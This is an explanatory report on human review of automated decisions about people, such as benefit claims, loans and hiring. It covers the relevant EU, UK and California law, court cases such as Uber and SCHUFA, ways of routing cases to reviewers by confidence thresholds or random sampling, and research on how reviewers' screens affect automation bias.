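# Human review of automated decisions: reviewers, rejection notices, appeals and escalation

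## Human review of automated decisions and the law that requires it

Human review of automated decisions means that a person checks what software has decided, or is about to decide, about somebody else, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit, shortlist a job applicant or leave a post online. Organisations offer it partly because a person may notice the software's mistakes, and partly because the law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California requires many of them to. In this report, an *automated decision* is a decision about a person that software produces and that takes effect with no meaningful human involvement. Much of the law depends on what counts as meaningful involvement.

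### One refused claim

In a hypothetical case, a woman applies to a public agency for help with her rent. The agency's software compares her declared income with payroll records, finds a mismatch, and produces a refusal. The refusal is wrong because the software treated a single payment of back pay as her regular monthly wage.

If the agency puts a caseworker between the software and the claimant, he is the first person who could change the result. He is a *reviewer*, meaning anyone who checks what software decided or recommended, before or after the decision takes effect. If he opens the file, notices the arrears and grants the claim, that is an *override*, a reviewer's decision to depart from the software. If he is unsure, he can pass the file to a senior officer with more authority or expertise, who could also grant the claim. This is called *escalation*. Faults in the software can be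 escalated too, since software that misreads one payment of arrears has probably misread others. The risk at this stage is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it.

If the agency still refuses, it sends a *rejection notice*, which tells the person about the adverse decision, the reasons for it and how to challenge it. Many people don't challenge the decision, some because they don't understand the notice. The agency can find out how many people don't understand it with a *comprehension test*, in which readers try to explain what a notice or screen means and what they can do next.

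The woman does understand it, and sends in an *appeal*, a request that the agency look at the decision again and change it. A second reviewer reads her payslips and can reverse the refusal. If that reviewer upholds it, the last person in the line is a judge on an independent tribunal. (For a loan it might be an ombudsman, and for a rejected job application there is often nobody short of a court.)

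The caseworker and the appeal reviewer do similar work, but the law treats them differently. The caseworker provides *human involvement*, which means taking part in a decision before it takes effect. This involvement is meaningful if the caseworker weighs the case and can change the outcome. The appeal reviewer provides *human intervention*, which means reviewing an automated decision after it was made, at the request of the person affected. The special rules on automated decisions give people a right to human intervention, but they don't apply to decisions with meaningful human involvement. So an agency that claims a caseworker weighed every file is also claiming that those rules give the woman no right to a second look. This gives the agency a reason to overstate the caseworker's part. Reed Smith's *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon* (2026) reports that the UK regulator has found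 superficial review of this kind among recruiters.

### Ten thousand refusals a month

Suppose the agency refuses 10,000 claims a month, 500 of them wrongly. These figures are invented, and later sections use them again. A caseworker who approved every refusal without reading it would be right 95% of the time. This is one reason why a record of steady agreement with the software reveals little about the caseworker.

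Suppose 1,000 of the refused people appeal, including 200 of the 500 who were wrongly refused. The reviewers correct 160 of the 200 wrong refusals. They also grant 10 claims that the software had rightly refused. Each of those 10 is a *false override*, which replaces a correct decision with a wrong one. The *overturn rate*, the share of decided appeals in which the original decision is reversed, is 170 in 1,000, or 17%. The *catch rate*, the share of wrong decisions put before reviewers that they correct, is 160 in 200, or 80%.

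Even with that respectable-looking result, 340 of the 500 wrong refusals stand, 300 because nobody appealed and 40 because the reviewers missed them. An agency can calculate its overturn rate from its own files, but not its catch rate, because it would have to know which decisions were wrong. One way to estimate the catch rate is to use a *seeded case*, a test case with a known error that a manager places in a reviewer's queue to see whether the reviewer catches it.

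### What the laws demand

Most of the law on human review of automated decisions is in five sets of rules. The EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and its Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates online platforms. The California Privacy Protection Agency has written regulations on automated decision-making by businesses.

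| Rules | The reviewer | The notice | The appeal | Applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person acting for the organisation, on request | No duty in Article 22; other articles cover it | Right to give one's view and contest | Since 25 May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A person acting for the organisation, on request | Information about the decision | Right to make representations and contest | Since 5 February 2026 |
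| AI Act, Articles 14, 26 and 86 | A competent, trained person with authority, while the system is in use | Notice of the system's use; explanation on request | None | From 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment |
| DSA, Articles 17, 20 and 21 | Qualified staff who supervise complaint decisions | Statement of reasons | Free internal complaint, then an outside body | Since 17 February 2024 for most platforms |
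| California regulations | A person who can interpret the output and change the decision | Notice before use, with the route of appeal | Appeal to a person, as an alternative to an opt-out | From 1 January 2027 |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a view, and a way to contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on an authorising law instead, and Article 22 requires only that this law lay down "suitable measures". A recital lists human intervention among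 the safeguards for every case, but recitals are not legally binding. The binding text therefore gives a refused benefit claimant a weaker guarantee of human review than someone refused a credit card.

The duty to explain comes from articles other than Article 22. They entitle people to meaningful information about the logic involved, and the EU Court of Justice interpreted them in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22. EDRi, a digital rights group that opposes the changes, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that a first compromise draft among the member states dropped them.

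The UK has loosened its restrictions on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the old Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, and *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* brought the whole section into force on 5 February 2026. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describing the change as one from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Organisations may now take significant decisions by software alone on most legal grounds. The main remaining restriction applies to special category data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

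In exchange, Article 22C attaches four safeguards to every such decision. The organisation must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply whatever the legal ground, so once software has refused her, the woman with the rent claim is arguably better placed in England than in France. She is worse placed in England if she didn't want software to decide her claim at all.

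Article 22D lets a minister declare by regulations, which Parliament must approve, that a given kind of human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, so the scope of the rules can change without a new Act. The Act also sets a much lower bar for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them. Apparently, it would be enough that an officer could have intervened, even if none did. Elsewhere the involvement has to be meaningful, and anyone judging whether it is must consider how far the decision rests on profiling.

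The Act does not define "meaningful" any further. For that, organisations have draft guidance of 31 March 2026. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making) the regulator expects the person involved to:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision;
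- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The person should do this for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked files get no human involvement. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either. In one of the draft's examples, which is close to the rent claim, a system makes automated decisions by using profiling to work out whether someone is entitled to a benefit, and how much. By contrast, a manager who reviews clocking-in data and then decides to warn a late employee is making the decision herself.

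The companion page, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), covers what happens after the decision. The notice must explain the particular outcome, so repeating the general privacy notice is not enough. It should cover the factors that counted, any profiling, and any influence of data from another organisation. The organisation must also explain how to challenge the decision, and should do so when it gives the person the decision. The reviewer should see all the data the system used and anything the claimant sends in, and should have authority to change the result. The organisation should record how the reviewer handled the case. It must act on a request within one month, which it can extend by two more if the case is complex or the person has made several requests. Most of the conditions on the reviewer are phrased as "should" rather than "must", which in the ICO's usage means that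 the regulator expects them but the statute does not spell them out.

None of this guidance is final. In July 2026, the ICO's *Technology* page gave winter 2026 as the date for the finished version. A separate statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions is also due under regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account where it is relevant, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, with no change in its core responsibilities. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November 2026, still described both documents as forthcoming.

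Under Article 14 of the AI Act, whoever builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Paragraph 11 of that article also requires the organisation to tell people that such a system is used to help make decisions about them. Article 86 lets a person who suffers a significant adverse decision ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. It gives no right to have the decision reconsidered, so a claimant who learns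 from the explanation that the software misread her wages would need a right of appeal under another law.

The EU has postponed these duties. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported a deal on a new timeline in May 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) lists the notice duty in Article 26(11) among the provisions affected. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the same high-risk classification, so in practice it will probably be delayed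 as well.

The EU's Digital Services Act is strongest on appeals. Article 17 requires a service that removes or restricts a post to give the user a statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated means, and how to seek redress. Article 20 requires platforms, except small ones, to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision. They must decide those complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The word "supervision" leaves open whether a qualified person has to read each complaint or may oversee a mostly automated process. Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator. That body normally has 90 days to decide, and the platform must engage with it in good faith but need not follow its decision.

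California's regulations apply when a business uses technology to replace or substantially replace human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, employment and health care. By default, the business must let consumers opt out, but it can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the system's output, consider the information the consumer provides to support the appeal, and have authority to change the decision. The business must explain how to appeal and make appealing easy. Nearly the same test of knowledge, analysis and authority determines whether a person's involvement *before* the decision keeps the technology outside the regulations. Public agencies are not businesses, so the regulations would not help the rent claimant.

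### How courts have tested the human role

The leading case on the human reviewer's role concerns Uber drivers in the UK and Portugal whose accounts the company had deactivated over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its risk staff, not its software, had made the decisions. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it on 4 April 2023. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic. Among other things, the company had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge those employees had. In a companion ruling the same day, the court ordered Uber to give drivers more information about its automated decisions.

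Uber lost this point because it could not prove what the people in that team did. They may well have been conscientious, but the court would not infer meaningful involvement from their existence. An organisation that wants to rely on its caseworkers therefore needs records of what they looked at and when they disagreed, which the ICO now also asks for in its draft.

In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a third party, such as a lender, "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores predicting whether people will repay. A woman who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had scored her, and it declined to give details, arguing that the lender had made the decision. On the facts before the Court, a poor score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases.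 The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap, because the lender would not know how the score was produced and the agency, which did know, would have no obligation to the applicant.

This means that if an organisation buys a risk score and adds caseworkers, but they refuse nearly everyone with a bad score, the scoring company may be the one taking automated decisions, with the duties that follow. It is unclear how often caseworkers must follow the score before they count as relying on it "strongly". In the 10,000 refusals, attentive caseworkers with perfect judgement would still agree with the software 95 times in 100. A high rate of agreement could therefore mean either that caseworkers approve refusals without scrutiny or that they carefully review a good system, and the judgment gives no method for telling which.

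### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Ben Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks this approach rests on a mistake. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe some form of human oversight. Green argues from the evidence then available that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, because they defer to bad recommendations, override good ones, and do not reliably tell the two apart. He concludes that requiring ineffective oversight gives governments permission to use flawed systems, because the caseworker's presence reassures the public, and leaves the caseworker to take the blame when something goes wrong. He would instead have an agency first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have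 a say before the system goes live.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) is largely a list of false assumptions, including that automation does not affect human judgement and that operators have the authority to decide. One of its examples is HART, a tool that police in Durham deployed in 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers made the final decision, but in practice they frequently followed the score. Another is the algorithm that England's exams regulator used for grades in 2020, where an external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied it. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system is deciding by itself and to design their oversight accordingly.

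Unlike Green, the EDPS says human oversight can be both meaningful and effective with deliberate design, clear roles and training. It calls oversight *meaningful* when a person is actively involved and in a position to improve decisions, and *effective* when that involvement measurably prevents harm or makes outcomes fairer.

The most practical version of this reply is in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. (Its title uses "intervention" mainly for what is here called involvement.) The draft starts from a warning by the EU's joint board of data protection authorities that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". It then turns "meaningful" into questions under four headings: the human, technology and design, process, and governance. These include whether reviewers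 can see more information than the algorithm used, and whether they can correct its data or set it aside. One example is a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud, which a person would recognise as a typing error. Another is an address field that is empty because the claimant's address is protected. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers cannot take such facts into account.

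In the same draft, the regulators acknowledge that people bring their own biases, and that focusing on the reviewer can hide the larger problem that the decision should not be made that way at all. This is close to Green's political step. But the regulators would let an organisation go ahead once it has arranged the right conditions, while Green would first require evidence that the reviewers catch errors.

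Green seems to be right on this narrower point. Authority, training and access to the file are plausible requirements, and a reviewer who lacks them can do little to help anyone, so the regulators' lists do rule out the worst arrangements. But these are conditions on what goes into a review, and none of the five sets of rules fixes a minimum catch rate. Article 14 of the AI Act comes nearest, by referring to *effective* oversight. The agency with 10,000 refusals could meet every condition in the ICO's draft and still leave 340 people wrongly refused each month.

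## Choosing which decisions a person reviews

The agency in the rent example refuses 10,000 claims a month. If a caseworker needs 15 minutes to read a file properly, reading them all would take 2,500 hours a month, the full-time work of about 17 people. An agency without that many caseworkers has to choose which refusals they review before the refusals take effect. This choice limits what the review can achieve, because even an excellent caseworker cannot correct a refusal he never sees.

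A case can reach a reviewer in six main ways, and an organisation can combine them.

| Route to a reviewer | What it catches | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | Potentially any error | Errors that a hurried or deferential reviewer misses |
| Low model confidence | Errors in borderline cases | Errors with a high confidence score |
| High stakes | Errors that would do the most damage | Errors in ordinary cases, and in cases whose stakes don't show in the file |
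| A rule that flags unusual facts | Kinds of error that somebody foresaw | New kinds of error |
| Random sampling | A few errors of every common kind | Nearly all individual errors |
| The person's request for a human | Errors that the person notices and can explain | Errors affecting people who don't ask or can't get through |

### Reading every case

Having a person read every case seems the safest option. If the reading is genuine, it also keeps an organisation outside the special rules on automated decisions. Many recruiters say they work this way. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO examined this claim between March 2025 and January 2026 with more than 30 employers that volunteered.

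The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it covers thought their recruitment tools only supported decisions. Typically, a tool scored each candidate's "fit" for the job from a written application or a skills test, and hiring managers viewed the scores on a dashboard and manually chose who would go forward. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. They prioritised the high scorers and rubber-stamped the rest, or did not intervene at all.

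In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and shows the manager the candidate's answers. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but she concentrates on the greens, may read some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, although she clicked the button to reject them. A person can therefore choose the successful candidate in a recruitment round where some rejections are solely automated, and the employer owes those rejected candidates the legal safeguards.

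The ICO refers to "most" employers and to what it "frequently saw" without giving counts, and it did not measure how many of the rejections were mistakes. Still, the pattern is plausible. A manager with one vacancy and 400 applicants can find someone good to hire in the green pile and has little reason to check the red pile, where the wrongly rejected candidates are. Managers were therefore using the colours to decide whom to review, although nobody had chosen that rule, and were overlooking the people a review is supposed to protect. An employer that promises to read every case is unlikely to keep that promise unless the caseload is small enough.

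### How a confidence threshold works

Many models attach a score between 0 and 1 to each output, usually described as the model's confidence. An organisation can turn this score into a routing rule as follows:

1. Collect past cases for which the right answer is known and which the model did not learn from.
2. Run the model on them, and record each score and whether the output was right.
3. For each possible cut-off, count the cases that fall below it and the errors that stay above it.
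4. Choose a cut-off that produces a manageable queue and leaves a tolerable number of errors.
5. Test that cut-off on fresh cases without adjusting it. Then send the cases below it to a person and let the others take effect.

The fifth step matters because a cut-off tuned to one set of cases will tend to look better on that set than on others. *When to Trust the Map* (2026), which matches software vulnerabilities to a catalogue of threats to cars, follows this practice. Its system uses two cut-offs to confirm high-scoring matches automatically, send middle-scoring ones to an analyst and hold back the lowest-scoring.

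*Sem-Detect* (2026), a tool for spotting academic peer reviews written by AI, shows what a threshold buys. With a cut-off of 0.80, the tool still classifies 79% of the reviews automatically, and 94.7% of those classifications are right. The remaining 5.3% are errors that no person would see. A badly placed cut-off wastes effort instead. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that sorts images of industrial surfaces by defect, with a deliberately cautious cut-off of 0.90. It sends 237 of 270 test images to a person in order to catch two errors. Both errors were among the 14 images that scored below 0.60, so a cut-off there would have caught them with 14 reviews. (Two errors are too few to set a cut-off by, but they are enough to show that 0.90 was expensive.)

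### Why the score may be wrong

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the model's accuracy, so that 90% of the outputs scored 0.9 are right. Many scores are not calibrated. In the surface-defect system, the 223 images scored between 0.60 and 0.90 had an average score of about 0.80, but the model classified all of them correctly. Staff spend time checking correct outputs when scores are too low, and claimants lose money when wrong refusals score high enough to be sent without review.

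The woman's rent claim could easily be one of these. The payroll record is complete, the amount is clear, and nothing in the data indicates that it was back pay, so there is no reason for a score based on that data to be low.

Organisations can recalibrate a score, for example by relabelling outputs scored 0.9 as 0.7 if only 70% of them are right. The scores then match how often the outputs are right, but the order of the cases barely changes, so an agency that reviews the 2,000 lowest scores would review nearly the same 2,000 cases as before.

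Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, tested how well a model's confidence separates the predictions reviewers accept from those they correct. They studied accounting software made by their employer, in which bookkeepers check how a model has categorised transactions. They measured the chance that a prediction the bookkeeper accepted had a higher score than one the bookkeeper corrected. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ordering would give 1. The model's own confidence gave 0.662, and recalibration raised this only to 0.672. The researchers then trained a second model to predict corrections, using facts such as how often bookkeepers had accepted predictions about the same supplier and how unusual the amount was, and this gave 0.845.

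In a simulation that sent the lowest-scoring 20% of transactions to people, scoring by the model's own confidence missed 36.3% of the needed corrections, and scoring by the second model missed 29.1%. The improvement is larger than it looks, because the figures imply that about 26% of the transactions needed correcting, so even a perfect score would have missed about 23% of the corrections with a queue that short. A more serious limitation is that the simulation counted an error only if a bookkeeper had corrected it. Any mistake that bookkeepers habitually accept would count as a correct prediction, and the second model would learn to keep it out of the queue.

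Language models can also state their confidence in words or numbers when asked. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, compared this with other ways of choosing cases. They used the records of 136 cancer patients, in which clinicians had already decided whether each change of drugs began a new line of treatment. A language model made the same decisions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers then simulated how many patients clinicians would have to review before only 5% of the group still had an uncorrected error:

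| How the simulation chose patients | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest stated confidence first | 62.2% |
| Least support from clinicians' past decisions first | 44.6% |
| With perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

The method based on past decisions starts with a rough estimate of how likely an output is to be wrong, and updates it as clinicians review similar ones:

estimated chance of error = (overturned + 4 × starting estimate) ÷ (reviewed + 4)

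The rent agency could use this formula for refusals that rest on a single month's pay, with a starting estimate of 10%. If caseworkers reviewed 16 of them and overturned 6, the estimate would rise to (6 + 0.4) ÷ 20, or 32%, and refusals of that kind would move up the queue whatever confidence the software stated. Choosing cases by stated confidence was better than choosing at random, but for an agency that already has a few hundred reviewed cases, the results of those reviews are probably a better guide.

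### One threshold, eight set-ups

Even a sensible threshold can fail because of a technical detail that nobody on the review team would notice. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, sort 1,200 questions put to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics. She compared eight set-ups of the model, which differed in details such as whether the instructions included examples or asked for reasoning before the answer. The eight set-ups matched the labels human coders had already given the questions at similar rates, between 68.2% and 70.3%.

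Yorke then applied one hypothetical rule to all eight set-ups, flagging any output with a score below 0.99 for human review. The share flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. Under the default set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of the outputs, and 83.6% of the rest matched the human label. About a third of the wrong labels would have gone through without human review. Under the set-up that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rule flagged 0.9% of the outputs, and about 98% of the wrong labels would have gone through.

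The experiment does not show that reasoning makes a model overconfident. The score was the probability that the model gave to a topic code at one point in its output, and when the reasoning came first, that point may have come before the final answer. Yorke also did not observe any reviewers, so the experiment does not show how many of the flagged errors they would have corrected. She tested one task and one model, and "wrong" means only that the model's code differed from the coders' choice. For example, one question, about a refuge for women facing domestic violence, could reasonably go under either crime or social welfare.

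The possible fault in the score is still a useful warning, because an agency with the same fault could tell the public that uncertain cases go to trained staff while 99% of its cases went through without review. Yorke also analysed 37 UK and EU policy documents. UK guidance describes sending uncertain or sensitive outputs to reviewers and recommends testing what triggers the handover, but the documents leave the choice of score and threshold largely to the organisation. At the least, an agency should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or its instructions, and investigate any sudden change in the share of cases flagged.

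Some organisations might prefer to run several versions of a model and review the cases where the versions disagree. In Yorke's data, that would have meant reviewing about 24% of the questions. But on 191 questions, all eight set-ups gave the same label and the human coders gave a different one. These questions made up about half of the default set-up's errors, and reviewers would not have seen any of them.

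### Rules, stakes and random samples

A rule can catch errors that score highly. The rent agency could send a caseworker every refusal in which one month's pay is more than double the previous month's, which would have caught the woman's back pay. Oni and colleagues' data suggest that such rules can be efficient. Changes of treatment involving a transplant made up 8.7% of changes but 34% of the model's errors, whereas routine switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of changes and 5.4% of errors. However, people can write a rule only for a kind of error they know about, and the researchers could see this pattern only because clinicians had already supplied the right answers.

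Routing by stakes puts effort where a mistake would do the most harm, even if mistakes there are rare. The agency might review every refusal where the claimant faces eviction, but the file may not mention that risk. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO's draft guidance recognises this problem and gives the example of a frozen bank account, which may be a nuisance to one person and a disaster for another. It encourages organisations to apply the legal safeguards to everyone unless they can reliably tell the two cases apart. To route by stakes, the agency has to ask about them on its application form.

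Of these methods, only random sampling shows what the others miss. Suppose the agency sends its 2,000 least certain refusals to caseworkers, and 300 of the month's 500 errors are among them. About one file in seven is wrong, so the caseworkers have plenty to correct and the system seems to work. The agency sends out the other 8,000 refusals without review, though 200 of them, or one in 40, are wrong.

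If the agency also draws 200 of those 8,000 files at random each month, the sample should contain about five errors (200 × 200 ÷ 8,000). Scaling five errors up to all 8,000 files gives the correct estimate of 200. With numbers this small, though, chance matters a good deal. In roughly nine months out of ten, the sample would contain between two and nine errors, giving estimates from 80 to 360. Over a year, the agency would check 2,400 files and find about 60 errors, and the estimate would usually fall between 150 and 250 a month. These estimates assume that caseworkers recognise errors when they see them, which seeded cases can test.

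Reviewing the sample corrects only about five wrong refusals a month and leaves 195 in place. The sample is useful mainly for what the agency learns from it. If three of the five involve back pay, the agency can write a rule about back pay and catch many of the other wrong refusals. Nobody has read the remaining 7,800 refusals, so they are still automated decisions.

### When the person asks for a human

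A claimant may want to speak to a person before there is a decision to appeal, often because a chatbot is handling her application. Asking for a person can let her supply facts that no score or rule would find, such as that a payment was arrears. But this helps only claimants who realise something is wrong and can get past the chatbot. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls the endless loop of automated replies "chatbot purgatory" and warns that it is especially harmful in urgent or sensitive matters such as disputed debts and health care.

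The obvious time to hand a case to a person is when someone asks for one. A handover can also be triggered by time. Salesforce's customer service software can offer a person after a fixed period without a resolution, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). A benefits agency would do well to make certain subjects, such as eviction, triggers too, so that a claimant in trouble doesn't have to know what to ask for.

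The person then needs enough information to continue the case. PYMNTS describes products that verify the caller's identity, pass on the full history, and let the employee open the same console the AI used. For the rent claim, the history should include her documents, any deadline, what the chatbot told her about her entitlement, and her own words. A caseworker who received only the chatbot's summary would inherit any mistake in it, such as back pay recorded as her monthly wage.

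Several governments have recently made some form of human contact compulsory. California's law (GovBuddy, *AB 1609*, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must offer a simple way to ask for a person during business hours. They must then make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes, or give her an appointment within one business day. They must also try to keep each later wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, and penalties are capped at $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law exempts credit reporting agencies, and hospitals when the communication concerns health care. According to PYMNTS, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a fixed time limit would push staff to end calls early.

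New York City's draft rules of 20 October 2026 would go further on access by letting a customer reach a person in a single step, such as a button or a voice command, without giving a reason, according to Infobae's *Nueva York propone frenar los “bucles sin salida”* (2026). If nobody were free, the business would have to explain another way to get help. It would also have to keep records of these conversations for at least three years. The rules were still a proposal in late November, when WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) appeared.

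The EU has had a narrower right for financial services sold at a distance since 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). A consumer dealing with a chatbot or automated adviser can ask for "human intervention". A European Parliament summary says this is meant to help her understand how the contract would affect her finances. The right entitles her to an explanation from a person, but does not entitle someone refused a loan to have the refusal reviewed.

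The American rules have a similar gap. California's law does not require the person who answers to have any power over the decision, so a business could connect a refused customer within 15 minutes to an employee who can only repeat the refusal. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts that human representatives will solve customers' problems if they have to follow scripts or lack authority, according to the National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*.

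## Designing the reviewer's screen

Suppose the woman's rent claim is among the refusals that a caseworker reviews before they take effect. His screen might show a red box marked "Refuse", a score of 0.94 and a button to confirm. Or it might show her application and payslips, and reveal the software's answer only after he has entered his own. Given the same fifteen minutes, he could well miss the back pay on the first screen but spot it on the second.

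In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen published an early experiment on how people use this kind of display. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and some of them saw an algorithm's recommendation. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review *Man and Machine* (2026), those who saw it predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. They also made fewer false predictions of reoffending for both black and white defendants, but the recommendation's effect on predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race.

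Green and colleagues also proposed three tests for such arrangements, which *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) lists. People should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it, judge its performance and their own well enough to know when to rely on it, and use it without racial or gender bias. Green and Chen's participants passed the first test but seem to have had trouble with the other two.

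### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Someone who sees an answer first tends to start from it and look for reasons to agree. If reviewers have to commit to their own answer before seeing the system's, a disagreement gives them a reason to reread the file. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and a deliberate pause before a diagnosis.

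Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI suggested a swap with an explanation, but in a quarter of the meals it missed the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some versions of the screen showed the suggestion at once, while others made people choose first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

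| Screen | Right, all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Choose first, wait or ask | 57% | 27% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing devices more than tripled the share of right answers. People still did much worse than they would have with no AI, and they followed nearly half of the wrong suggestions. The three devices did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a 30-second wait.

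Over all the meals, the devices made almost no difference (57% against 56%), so the help they gave when the AI was wrong must have been offset by a little harm when it was right. The averages imply that people answered correctly on about 67% of the meals where the AI was right with the devices and 72% without them, though this gap is inferred from rounded figures. A similar gap could matter a great deal to the rent agency, because its software is right 95% of the time. Across 10,000 refusals, a gain of 19 points on the 500 wrong ones would correct 95 more of them, while a loss of 5 points on the 9,500 right ones would add 475 false overrides. This is not a forecast, since deciding a rent claim is very different from rearranging a meal. An agency might also accept several undeserved payments to prevent one undeserved eviction, but it should count both kinds of mistake before it judges the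 new screen a success.

The more workers liked and trusted a screen, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong, so an agency shouldn't choose a design by asking staff which they prefer. The benefits were also uneven. When the AI was wrong, the devices raised the share of people who got the whole swap right from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy effortful thinking. For everyone else, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

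Some evidence comes from people with more relevant expertise. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, cite three studies of experts in support of letting people form a view before using the AI to check it. They conclude that this order can make decisions more accurate and help people rely on the AI more appropriately.

The rent agency would find this hard to copy. If it sends caseworkers only refusals, they know the software's answer before opening the file. To hide the answer, the agency would have to mix in claims the software had approved and pay caseworkers to read them. In return, the caseworkers might notice wrong approvals, and the screen would record what each of them thought before seeing the software's answer. Uber had no comparable evidence of independent judgement to show the Amsterdam court.

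### Scores, colours and grades

A score or colour summarises a file so that a reviewer can take it in at a glance. This saves time, but it also lets the reviewer look no further, as the hiring manager in the ICO's case study did with the red candidates. Showing the AI's confidence does not obviously help. One version of the meal screen gave a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure, and people did not do significantly better with it than with the suggestion alone.

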